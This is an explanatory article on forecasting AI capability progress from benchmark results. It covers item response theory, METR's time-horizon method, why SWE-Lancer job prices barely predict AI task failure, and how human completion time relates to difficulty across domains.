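# Forecasting AI progress from benchmarks when a task's value does not track its difficulty

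## What a forecast from benchmarks needs

Forecasting AI progress from benchmarks means using AI systems' results on fixed sets of tasks to estimate when later systems will manage tasks that today's systems cannot. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent a task or set of abilities, and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. In practice, a benchmark has anywhere from thirty to several thousand questions, a rule for marking the answers, and a final score given as a percentage. Many newer benchmarks test AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and lets it work through a job in many steps.

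A forecaster cares most about the tasks that no AI system has done yet, and for those there are no successes to count. A task attribute can help. This is a property that someone can record for each task, such as its price, how long it takes a person, or how easy the result is to check. If AI systems have so far done tasks in order of that attribute, such as short tasks before long ones, then the attribute gives some idea of when they will do a task that is still undone.

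Newcomers often confuse human completion time, task value and difficulty. Human completion time is how long a person with the relevant skill takes to do the task without AI help. Task value is what someone would pay, or did pay, to have it done. Difficulty is how unlikely AI systems are to complete the task, judging by which systems succeed and which fail. To take two invented examples, a ten-minute fix to a shop's broken checkout page might be worth thousands of dollars to the owner, while a week of tidying old files might be worth almost nothing. Knowing these times and values isn't enough to determine whether an AI agent could do either task.

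The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real tasks from an internal code repository at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The code's maintainers needed less than five minutes for one task, writing simple comments in ten files, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all 30 runs. An outside programmer spent 93 minutes on the same task, so the time also depends on who does it.

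### Why a rising score is not yet a trend

The obvious forecast is to plot the best score on a benchmark against time and extend the line. To see why that goes wrong, it helps to have a model of where scores come from. The simplest one belongs to item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together from successes and failures. It gives each AI system one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and sets the chance of success at

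$$P = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For example, a system with ability 2 would succeed 73% of the time on a task of difficulty 1, 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 2, and 12% of the time on a task of difficulty 4.

The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the system succeeds 50% of the time, less than 0.05 at 95%, and about 0.01 at 99%. A gain in ability therefore barely moves the score on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says the useful signal comes from items close to the moving frontier. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is a much better model. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande,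 an old common-sense test. (The floor can be above 0%, since guessing on four-option questions yields 25%, and errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%.) Benchmarks often reach the ceiling. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took unusually long to do so, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) now counts it as clearly saturated.

Between floor and ceiling, the shape of the curve depends on which tasks the designers chose. Imagine two invented benchmarks and a line of AI systems whose ability rises by exactly one unit a year, starting from 0. All the tasks in benchmark A have difficulty 1. In benchmark B, half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 4. The success model then produces these scores:

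| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Benchmark B | 45% | 50% | 55% | 63% | 75% | 87% |

Progress in the same systems, improving at a constant rate, would seem to level off after year 2 to someone watching benchmark A and to accelerate at about the same time to someone watching benchmark B.

Real benchmarks are uneven in this way. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In 10 of the 25, spreading the items evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the range. Eight had a gap of at least a tenth of the range with no items in it. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that developers often use to monitor training,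 the five largest gaps cover about half the range. Larger benchmarks can also have wide gaps. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, has one that covers 16.5% of the range. Sun and colleagues also prove that an improvement confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap can go undetected however often the test is repeated. They claim only that an even spread is a reasonable default when nobody has said which difficulties matter.

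Some people object that benchmark percentages have no natural unit. On a set of 300 problems, a gain of 20 points means 60 more problems solved. That could come from a broad advance in mathematical skill or from one new trick that solves 60 similar problems. The score can still rank systems roughly and mark a milestone. It does not support the claim that AI is halfway to automating mathematics, or that progress slowed last year. Extending the trend line to 100% gives, at best, a date for solving that particular set of problems.

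Forecasters can estimate ability and plot that instead of benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using the success model with an extra slope for each benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. Because the benchmarks overlap, a model that has reached the ceiling on one still has informative scores on others. The method removes much of the stretching and squeezing, but it doesn't help with a task that no system has solved.

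Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the best system has ability 3 and fails a task eight times out of eight. If the task has difficulty 6, the probability of eight failures in a row is 68%. If it has difficulty 10, the probability is 99%. The results are compatible with both values, and a still higher difficulty would fit slightly better, so they give only a rough lower bound. Yet if ability rises by one unit a year, the best system will reach even odds of success in three years if the difficulty is 6 and in seven if it is 10. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with real data. Hardly any model did well on the newest benchmarks, so their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are much less certain and, they think, probably too high. A forecast of when AI will do something new therefore needs information about the task from outside the AI results.

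### The forecasting procedure

Forecasters have used human completion time more than any other task attribute. METR's time horizon, introduced by Kwa and colleagues, is based on it. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which its fitted success rate is 50%, or another stated rate.

1. Record the attribute for every task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where there is no successful attempt to time, researchers estimate.
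2. Let each model attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study, and mark every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each model separately, fit the success rate against the logarithm of human completion time.
4. Find the completion time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.
5. Plot the logarithm of that time against the model's release date, fit a straight line through all the models, and extend it.

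The curve in step 3 is

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where t is the human completion time of the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fit finds for the model. When t equals h the bracket is zero and P is 50%, so h is the time horizon. This is the basic success model again, with log h in the place of ability and log t in the place of difficulty, plus a slope β for how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The important change is that a stopwatch now supplies the difficulty, where item response theory would estimate it from AI results. Kwa and colleagues point out two conveniences of this: one model's result no longer depends on how other models did, and ability comes out in minutes.

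The same formula is easier to work with as odds, P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^β. If an imaginary model has a horizon h of 60 minutes and a slope β of 1, its odds of success are four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task and one to four (20%) on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

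For models released between 2019 and early 2025, step 5 gave a line on which the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was 110 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That figure is the time the tasks take people, not the time the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

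Hours are at least a unit that exists outside the benchmark, but the choice of tasks still matters a good deal. In the March note, METR names this choice as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to a little over seven.

### Four requirements for the attribute

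The same five steps could be applied to attributes other than time, such as price or the number of files a programmer has to change. Researchers at Fulcrum, who evaluate AI capabilities, proposed in May 2026 that an attribute has to meet four requirements before the result deserves any trust: it should be measurable, interpretable, stable in its trend, and sufficient.

An attribute is measurable if someone can obtain or estimate it before any AI system can do the task. Otherwise the task one wants to forecast has no place on the axis, and no one can tell when the trend line has reached it. Difficulty itself would be the ideal attribute to extrapolate, but it is not measurable in this sense. Human completion time is measurable for tasks that take minutes or hours, though with some noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's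 true length. For longer tasks, completion times are becoming hard to collect. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that the larger suite was nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

An attribute is interpretable if people can judge roughly where a task falls on it without running an experiment. The ability scale of Ho and colleagues is not interpretable. GPT-5 scores about 2.6 on it, and a simple extrapolation reaches about 4.4 by October 2028, but readers can't tell whether their own work is a 4.4. Even if the forecast is sound, they learn when AI will reach a score but not which tasks that score covers. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or converting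 the scores into time horizons, which makes hours the unit again.

Stability of the trend matters because the last step of the procedure extrapolates the past growth rate, and errors in that rate compound. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years from o1's release at 218 days per doubling. If the true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by another 4.8 years. A forecaster can therefore tolerate a measurement that is off by a constant factor, but can't get a usable date from an attribute on which progress is erratic or changes pace for unknown reasons. The same paper found signs of a faster trend from 2024 onwards, which is some cause for concern.

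The fourth requirement is the most demanding. A sufficient attribute explains most of the difficulty, so that other attributes add little once it is known:

$$\text{difficulty} = f(\text{attribute}) + \varepsilon$$

with a small remainder ε. If human completion time were sufficient, it would not matter which two-hour tasks went into a benchmark, because all two-hour tasks would be about equally hard for a given model. They are not, quite: on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

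Suppose, hypothetically, that a model succeeds at 70% of tidy two-hour tasks, which have a clear goal and an automatic check, and at 20% of untidy ones, which have neither. Its success rate would be 65% on a benchmark with nine tidy tasks for every untidy one, but 45% in an office where the two kinds are equally common. Its 50% horizon is therefore longer than two hours on the benchmark and shorter than two hours in the office, so a forecast based on the benchmark gives too early a date for the office.

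An attribute that is only very weakly related to success causes a cruder failure, because the fitted curve is almost flat and the point where it crosses 50% can fall nearly anywhere. For example, the axis might be price instead of time, with a slope β of 0.1. A model that succeeds at half of all $1,000 jobs has its 50% point at $1,000. If a few lucky runs raise that success rate to 55% and the slope stays the same, the 50% point rises to about $7,400. With a slope of 1, it would rise to only about $1,220. Price is a real candidate for the axis because it is recorded for many jobs and easy to understand, but it had surprisingly little to do with difficulty on the freelance software jobs in the SWE-Lancer benchmark.

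## Testing whether a task's price predicts its difficulty

OpenAI built SWE-Lancer in early 2025 from more than 1,400 software jobs on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Clients had paid about $1 million in total for these jobs. Because the price paid for each job is known, researchers can check whether AI systems fail more often on more expensive jobs.

The 764 coding tasks are worth $414,775 in total. For each one, the model receives a description of the problem and the codebase, and has to fix the bug or build the feature. The tasks range from 15-minute fixes to features that take several weeks, according to DX's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, and their prices range from $50 to $32,000, according to Noever and McKee's *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). OpenAI graded the model's code with end-to-end tests, which operate the finished program roughly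 as a user would. It paid 100 professional engineers to write and check these tests.

The other 724 tasks, worth $585,225 in total, are management choices. The model sees the problem, the codebase from before the fix, and several proposals that freelancers submitted, and it must pick one of the proposals. It passes if it makes the same choice as the original manager. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark* (2025) mentions a separate study in which experienced engineers agreed with the original choices 99% of the time.

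Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah (2025) report in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks and 44.9% of its management tasks, and earned about $403,000, counting the full price of each task it passed. According to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, an independent implementation of the benchmark, GPT-4o passed 8.0% of the coding tasks and 37.0% of the management tasks in a smaller set of 463. Models have improved enormously since these early results, but whether price predicts failure doesn't depend on which model is best.

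### What METR found

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time horizon method to benchmarks that other people built. On one of them, SWE-Lancer, METR found no significant correlation between o1's success on a task and the task's price range. This surprised the researchers because the benchmark seemed to require skills similar to those in METR's own software tasks, where longer tasks are clearly harder. They advised against calculating a "task value horizon" from SWE-Lancer.

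Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time horizon paper, returned to this point in a January 2026 note for METR. He credits OpenAI with the observation that a job's price doesn't correlate with success, and writes that he still doesn't know why, since price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs. The Fulcrum researchers who proposed the four requirements say a little more mildly that task value is "not very correlated" with difficulty.

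None of them gives a correlation coefficient, a confidence interval or the number of tasks behind the claim. Without these, "not significantly correlated" could mean that the researchers measured the relationship precisely and found it close to zero, or that they measured it too roughly to detect a useful relationship. With one result for each of the 198 coding tasks in the smaller set, any correlation stronger than about 0.14 would count as significant. If METR instead compared success rates across a handful of price bands, as the phrase "price range" suggests, it could have missed a stronger correlation.

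METR also doesn't specify whether its comparison covers coding tasks, management tasks or both. The price of a management task seems to be the payment for the job itself, while the model only has to choose between proposals for it. Choosing the best plan for a $5,000 feature may be no harder than for a $500 fix. Mixing the two kinds of task could therefore hide a relationship between price and difficulty among the coding tasks.

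Noever and McKee write that the best models on SWE-Lancer struggled especially with complex, large-scale projects. They give no figures, and complex projects are not always expensive, but their claim is some evidence against the idea that job size is unrelated to failure.

Later studies of freelance work don't settle whether price predicts difficulty. Noever and McKee's benchmark has 1,115 priced tasks, but the tasks are synthetic ones based on job posts, and a statistical model estimated each price from the skills listed in the post. A correlation between success and those prices would mostly reflect which skills the tested AI models have. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects with known prices, but the best agent tested completed only 2.5% of them, too few to estimate how success varies with price.

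*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most promising data, covering 322 completed Upwork jobs, each with a fixed price and a verified payment. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and marked the agents' work against them. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the web and software jobs, 31% of the accounting and consulting jobs and 21% of the administrative jobs. A test of whether price predicts difficulty would therefore have to compare jobs within a category, since otherwise it would partly measure how much administrative work costs relative to programming. The jobs were also chosen to be simple, which probably narrows the range of prices.

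### Why a weak relationship ruins the forecast

A weak predictor is still better than none for ranking tasks, but it can be worse than none for forecasting. This is because a nearly flat success curve can put the 50% price almost anywhere, as in the earlier example with $1,000 jobs. A formula for that price shows how widely it can vary.

Take the usual success curve with price on the axis:

$$P = \sigma\big(a - b\,\ln(\text{price}/\text{median})\big)$$

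The success rate at the median price is σ(a), and b is the slope. Success is 50% where ln(price/median) = a/b, and so

$$\text{50\% price} = \text{median} \times e^{a/b}$$

Dividing by a small b greatly magnifies any error in a, and exponentiating a/b magnifies it much further.

Suppose an invented benchmark has a median price of $500, and the model's success rate at that price is either 45% or 55%. The value of a is then −0.2 or +0.2, and the 50% prices are:

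| Success at the median price | b = 0.05 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $9 | $409 |
| 55% | $27,700 | $611 |
| Change in the 50% price | about 3,000-fold | about 1.5-fold |

A difference of ten percentage points is small. If a model passes half of 198 tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 43% to 57%. With b = 0.05, a model that succeeds on half of all $500 jobs succeeds on 53% of $50 jobs and 45% of $32,000 jobs. Because the success rate changes so little with price, luck alone could move the 50% price from a few dollars to almost the top of SWE-Lancer's price range.

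Uncertainty in the slope, b, makes the problem worse. With the success rate held at 55%, the 50% price is about $3,700 at b = 0.1, $27,700 at b = 0.05, and some $260 billion at b = 0.01. If the confidence interval for b includes zero, the 50% price has no upper limit. If b is negative, the model does better on expensive jobs than on cheap ones, so it succeeds more than half the time above the "50% price" instead of below it.

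A forecaster who went ahead anyway would also tend to get dates that are too early. Suppose success at the median price rises from 45% to 55% in one year and ability keeps growing at the same rate. With b = 1, the model reaches a 50% success rate on million-dollar jobs about 18 years later. With b = 0.05, it takes less than six months, because the fitted curve treats a million-dollar job as only slightly harder than a $500 one. Random errors in the recorded prices flatten the fitted slope, so poor price data will generally make the forecast date earlier.

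### Two links between price and failure

Kwa's expectation has two parts. Expensive jobs should take people longer, and jobs that take people longer should be harder for AI systems. If price matters only through hours, in a linear model the correlation between price and failure is the product of the two separate correlations. Suppose, for illustration, that price correlates 0.5 with hours and hours correlate 0.6 with failure:

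$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$$

Although neither link is bad, price would account for only 9% of the variation in failure (0.3 squared), compared with 36% for hours. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation, and it means that some of the disappointment with price should have been expected.

But attenuation of this size would not be enough to explain METR's result. With 198 separate task results, a true correlation of 0.3 would almost always be significant. If the links were 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation would be 0.12, and a test on 198 tasks would miss it more often than not. So either METR's comparison was too coarse to detect a moderate correlation, or at least one of the links is weaker on SWE-Lancer than one would guess. The explanations below are all hypotheses, and nobody seems to have tested them on the benchmark itself.

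Urgency and client budgets affect the price. A company may pay a lot for a ten-minute fix if its customers can't log in, and very little for a week of tidying up code. Noever and McKee suspect that the price in a job post is sometimes just "an arbitrary guess by the client", which would weaken the link between price and hours. The tasks in SWE-Lancer all come from one company, the expense-software maker Expensify, so differences between rich and poor clients can't explain a weak link there, but urgency and the company's own pricing habits still could.

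Upwork's wider data also count against this explanation, though only indirectly. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis of those data, compares job posts that involve AI with posts that don't. Within the same type of work and the same month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs, while hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. AI-related contracts also ran to more hours, so the bigger budgets seem to pay for more work rather than more expensive work. However, the analysis compares two large groups of posts, and the hours come from hourly contracts rather than fixed-price ones, so individual jobs could still be priced haphazardly. Asking the freelancers how long each SWE-Lancer job took would show how much the price per hour varies.

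**Most prices may be too close together to reveal a correlation.** The benchmark's most expensive job costs 640 times as much as its cheapest, but the average coding task is worth only $543, so at most a tenth of the coding tasks can have cost $5,430 or more. If doubling the price halved the odds of success, and the success rate were 50% at $500, the rate would fall from 91% to less than 2% between $50 and $32,000, but only from 67% to 33% between $250 and $1,000.

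Even the smaller drop should be visible in a couple of hundred tasks, so a narrow price range would not be enough on its own to remove the correlation entirely. Anyone with the task list could check this in an afternoon by plotting the prices and reporting the slope b with its uncertainty. A narrow range systematically shrinks the correlation, but it only makes the slope less certain.

**The grading is noisy.** Random grading errors weaken every correlation, but only modestly unless they are very common. If tests give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of attempts, and the model succeeds about half the time, a correlation of 0.3 drops to 0.24. It would drop to 0.1 only if a third of all verdicts were wrong. Inspect Evals removed three of the 198 coding tasks (1.5%) because of faults. There may be more undetected faults, but an error rate of a third seems very unlikely because engineers verified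 each test three times.

Grading mistakes that depend on the size of the job are more worrying. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues and found that 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR's researchers reviewed a subset of the attempts and found none that the maintainers could have merged unchanged. It seems plausible that tests overlook more on a large feature than on a small fix, since a large feature has more parts to get wrong. If so, expensive jobs will appear easier than they are and the slope will flatten. To test this, engineers who don't know the price could review a random sample of passes and failures from each price band.

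SWE-Lancer's prices may reflect how many hours a job takes a person, which may be a poor guide to how hard the job is for AI. A freelancer may spend most of a long job learning an unfamiliar codebase, which a model can read in minutes. A misplaced button may take a person ten minutes to fix, but a model that can't use the screen well may fail to fix it at all. This is plausible for a benchmark built around an app with a user interface, since Kwa notes that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software or mathematics. However, the explanation would make SWE-Lancer quite different from METR's own software tasks, on which hours predict failure well.

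The most useful measurement would come from paying several programmers to do a random sample of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks and recording how long they take. Researchers could then test separately whether price tracks hours and whether hours predict AI success. If success falls with hours about as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the problem is that price tracks hours poorly, and human completion time remains a useful attribute. If it doesn't, SWE-Lancer is evidence against human completion time as well as against price. If one has to guess, urgency and budgets are the most natural explanation, but the evidence is thin.

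### A test for any attribute

Other attributes will also seem like sensible predictors of difficulty and turn out to predict little, as price did. METR has already found this with video length in tests of video understanding. For any candidate attribute, a researcher can produce four pieces of information that could have prevented much of the confusion about SWE-Lancer.

1. **Slope.** Fit the success curve for each model separately and report b. METR regards the relationship as too weak for a horizon if, for more than half of the models, doubling the attribute raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. In the formula above, that corresponds to b = 0.36. The average on METR's own tasks is around 0.87 in the same units.

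2. **Interval.** Report the uncertainty in b, because a slope near zero is only informative if the interval rules out useful slopes. When the relationship is weak, the 95% interval extends to about

$$\pm\frac{2}{s\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

on either side, where n is the number of tasks, P is the model's average success rate and s is the standard deviation of the attribute's logarithm. With 198 tasks and s = 1, this is ±0.28 for a model that passes half of them, which is just enough to exclude 0.36. For a model that passes 8%, as GPT-4o did on the coding tasks, it is ±0.52, and a result of zero proves nothing. METR gives a good example of an informative null result. On 3,000 video questions, GPT-4o-mini's success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, with an interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. Even the steepest slope in that interval is far too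 flat for a forecast.

3. **Range covered.** State the lowest and highest values of the attribute and how many tasks lie near each end, and don't quote a 50% point far outside them. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that, if this trend continued, success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, and the benchmark has no such videos. METR's software tasks, by comparison, span a factor of about 10,000 in length, which makes moderate errors in the recorded times much less harmful.

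4. **Held-out models.** Fit the slope on older models only. Then take newer models, predict which tasks each will pass from its average score and the old slope, and compare this with simply giving every task the model's average score. If the attribute doesn't improve the predictions, it has no place in a forecast, however good the fit on older models. Slopes can change as models improve: on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, METR found that human completion time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

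## Testing whether human completion time predicts difficulty

Human completion time predicts difficulty far better than price does, at least for software. Kwa and colleagues averaged models' success rates on each of METR's tasks and compared the averages with the time each task takes a person. A linear fit to the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

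Human completion time should predict difficulty because longer tasks usually have more steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting through each minute of human work without a fatal mistake. It will then complete 90% of ten-minute tasks, 55% of one-hour tasks and 9% of four-hour tasks. METR and the philosopher Toby Ord both suggest this explanation. Ord points out that it implies success rates fall exponentially with task length, instead of following METR's logistic curve. The explanation would also account for why video length predicts so little, because a question about an hour-long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one.

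If every task carried the same risk of failure per minute, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. We would expect this wider gap if some tasks were risky from the first minute while others stayed fairly safe for hours, so it is a hint that human completion time doesn't fully capture difficulty.

### Estimating difficulty from AI results alone

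Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the link in a different way. They estimated each task's difficulty purely from which models passed it, and only then compared the estimates with human times. Their success model is

$$P = \sigma\big(a\,(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve has one slope for each model, whereas this one has a slope for each task. The data were passes and failures on METR's 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks. Since METR runs each model several times per task, Liu and colleagues counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts.

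Only 51% of the possible pairs of AI model and task had results, but that seems to be enough to rank the tasks by difficulty. Deleting half of these results and refitting the statistical model hardly changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97).

For METR's tasks they then fitted a line:

$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

The line fit well, accounting for 81% of the variation in log time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to a task about 2.26 times as long, so three extra units correspond to one about 11.5 times as long.

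Liu and colleagues had reason to expect difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. If the ability of the best models rises steadily from year to year while their time horizon grows exponentially, then ability must rise linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so the same relationship should hold for it. But this argument is about trends across models, and it doesn't guarantee that any two tasks of equal length are equally hard.

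The line is appealing in practice because it converts difficulty into minutes without anyone timing people. Liu and colleagues tried this on the four other benchmarks, some of which allow a much better check of the conversion than others.

Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges from professional competitions, is the best test because it has real human times, measured as the time until someone first solved each challenge. The predicted times correlated with the real ones at an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% of them were between half and twice the real time. Estimates of the human times that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions worked less well. Both models' estimates ranked the tasks roughly correctly but were consistently too high.

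SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, which annotators sorted into four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median prediction rose from each category to the next and matched the categories better than the language models' guesses did. But the categories estimate how long an engineer would take after spending a few hours with the codebase, while METR's times are for outsiders. Outside programmers recruited by Kwa and colleagues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the shortest category. A method calibrated on outsiders' times should therefore predict well over 15 minutes for many of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, so close agreement with the labels would partly count against it.

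Nobody has checked the durations that the method estimates for MLE-bench and GDPval, because this comparison has no exact human times for either benchmark. MLE-bench consists of machine learning competitions. Liu and colleagues split each of 38 competitions into three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median competitor, and winning a medal. The method estimated shorter times for valid submissions than for the other two tasks, but this result was almost guaranteed, since a model can't win a medal without a valid submission. GDPval covers office work and other professional tasks from 44 occupations, and another AI model marked the answers.

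The calibrated scale gives a doubling time of about six months for the time horizon, close to METR's seven. This agreement is only partly independent evidence, though Liu and colleagues regard it as independent validation, because their scale is calibrated in minutes using METR's tasks. The time horizons themselves agree less well. Liu and colleagues put the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly two hours, while Kwa's January note for METR gives it 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

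Like any method that uses only AI results, this one can't estimate the human completion time of a task that no system has completed, and Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the Cybench test. Someone still has to obtain human times for those tasks directly.

### Why tasks of equal length can differ so much

Much of the R² of 0.81 comes from the wide range of METR's tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank a three-second question about file names as easier than a day of programming, so the high R² doesn't show that human completion time is nearly sufficient to predict difficulty.

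Suppose that difficulty consists of log time plus everything else that makes a task hard. Let s be the standard deviation of log time among the tasks, and e the standard deviation of everything else, both measured in doublings of human time. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

To see the effect of the range, imagine tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 seconds to 16 hours. This is a simplification of METR's real suite. The range is almost 15 doublings, which makes s about 4.3, and an R² of 0.81 then implies that e is about 2.1. If e stays the same and only the range of tasks changes, R² falls quickly:

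| Range of human times | R² (illustration) |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds to 16 hours | 0.81 |
| 1 minute to 16 hours | 0.66 |
| 15 minutes to 4 hours | 0.24 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 0.07 |

The relationship between time and difficulty is the same in all four rows. An e of two doublings is a factor of four, so a two-hour task could easily be as hard as a typical half-hour task or a typical eight-hour one. This fits GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of around two hours, where it always passes some tasks and always fails others.

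The real suite is also less evenly spread across completion times than the imaginary one. The real suite has 66 tasks of under half a minute, which every model since GPT-3.5 passes at least 95% of the time, and a little over 100 tasks of a minute or more, where success is much lower. Kwa and colleagues point out this jump in success rates. The jump alone would produce a fairly high R² even if time didn't predict success within either group. Time does have some predictive power within the groups, but the R² for tasks of more than a few minutes would be more useful to report.

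The Cybench result may be a real example of the range effect. If nearly all predictions fall within a factor of two of the true value but R² is only 0.45, then either the human times in the test were fairly close together or the few misses were very large.

Some of the scatter is error in the human times. If 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, as METR estimates, then the error of a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings. In the illustration above, that would explain about a third of the variance that human time does not explain. For the longer tasks that it timed, METR has an average of three or four successful attempts each, and averaging them would reduce the share to about a tenth. Errors in the AI results also add to the scatter, but a good part of it probably reflects real differences between tasks.

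### Time across different kinds of work

The differences grow when the kind of work changes. METR's July 2025 comparison of domains covered nine benchmarks outside its own suite, including science questions, mathematics competitions, competitive programming, computer use and self-driving. For benchmarks with published results on individual tasks or groups of tasks, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. For the many benchmarks where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

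The best models had horizons between 50 minutes and somewhat over 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Their horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter. These horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software had improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of around 20 months. (For driving, METR counted an hour without the driver having to take over as success at an hour-long task.)

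A factor of 40 to 100 is a very large gap for an attribute that is supposed to explain most of the difficulty. With METR's usual slope, a model that passes 90% of software tasks of a certain length would pass only 14% to 27% of computer-use tasks of the same length. The gap also makes BRIDGE's converted times misleading for computer-use tasks. A two-minute computer-use task would be as hard for a model as a software task of 80 to 200 minutes, so a scale calibrated on software would assign it the longer time.

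The exact factor is uncertain because the human times for OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, come from the lengths of recorded demonstrations, and METR had to assume the slope, which can cause large errors when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length. More than 75% of a sample of failed OSWorld attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so better clicking tools might close much of the gap. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, the other benchmark, where agents can read a page's underlying structure. All these figures describe models from early 2025 or before. Computer use may have caught up since, but that would also suggest that different kinds of work have separate trends.

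Time can also look like a better predictor than it is. In LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, models' success rates fall much more steeply with human time than they do on METR's tasks. METR estimated that the easy problems take a person about 8 minutes and the hard ones about 40. For the slope to match the one on METR's tasks, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, rather than five. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons besides length. They probably need a cleverer idea, which takes people a little longer to find but stops models altogether. Time is an excellent predictor within that benchmark, but a slope fitted to it would give misleading predictions for long, routine problems.

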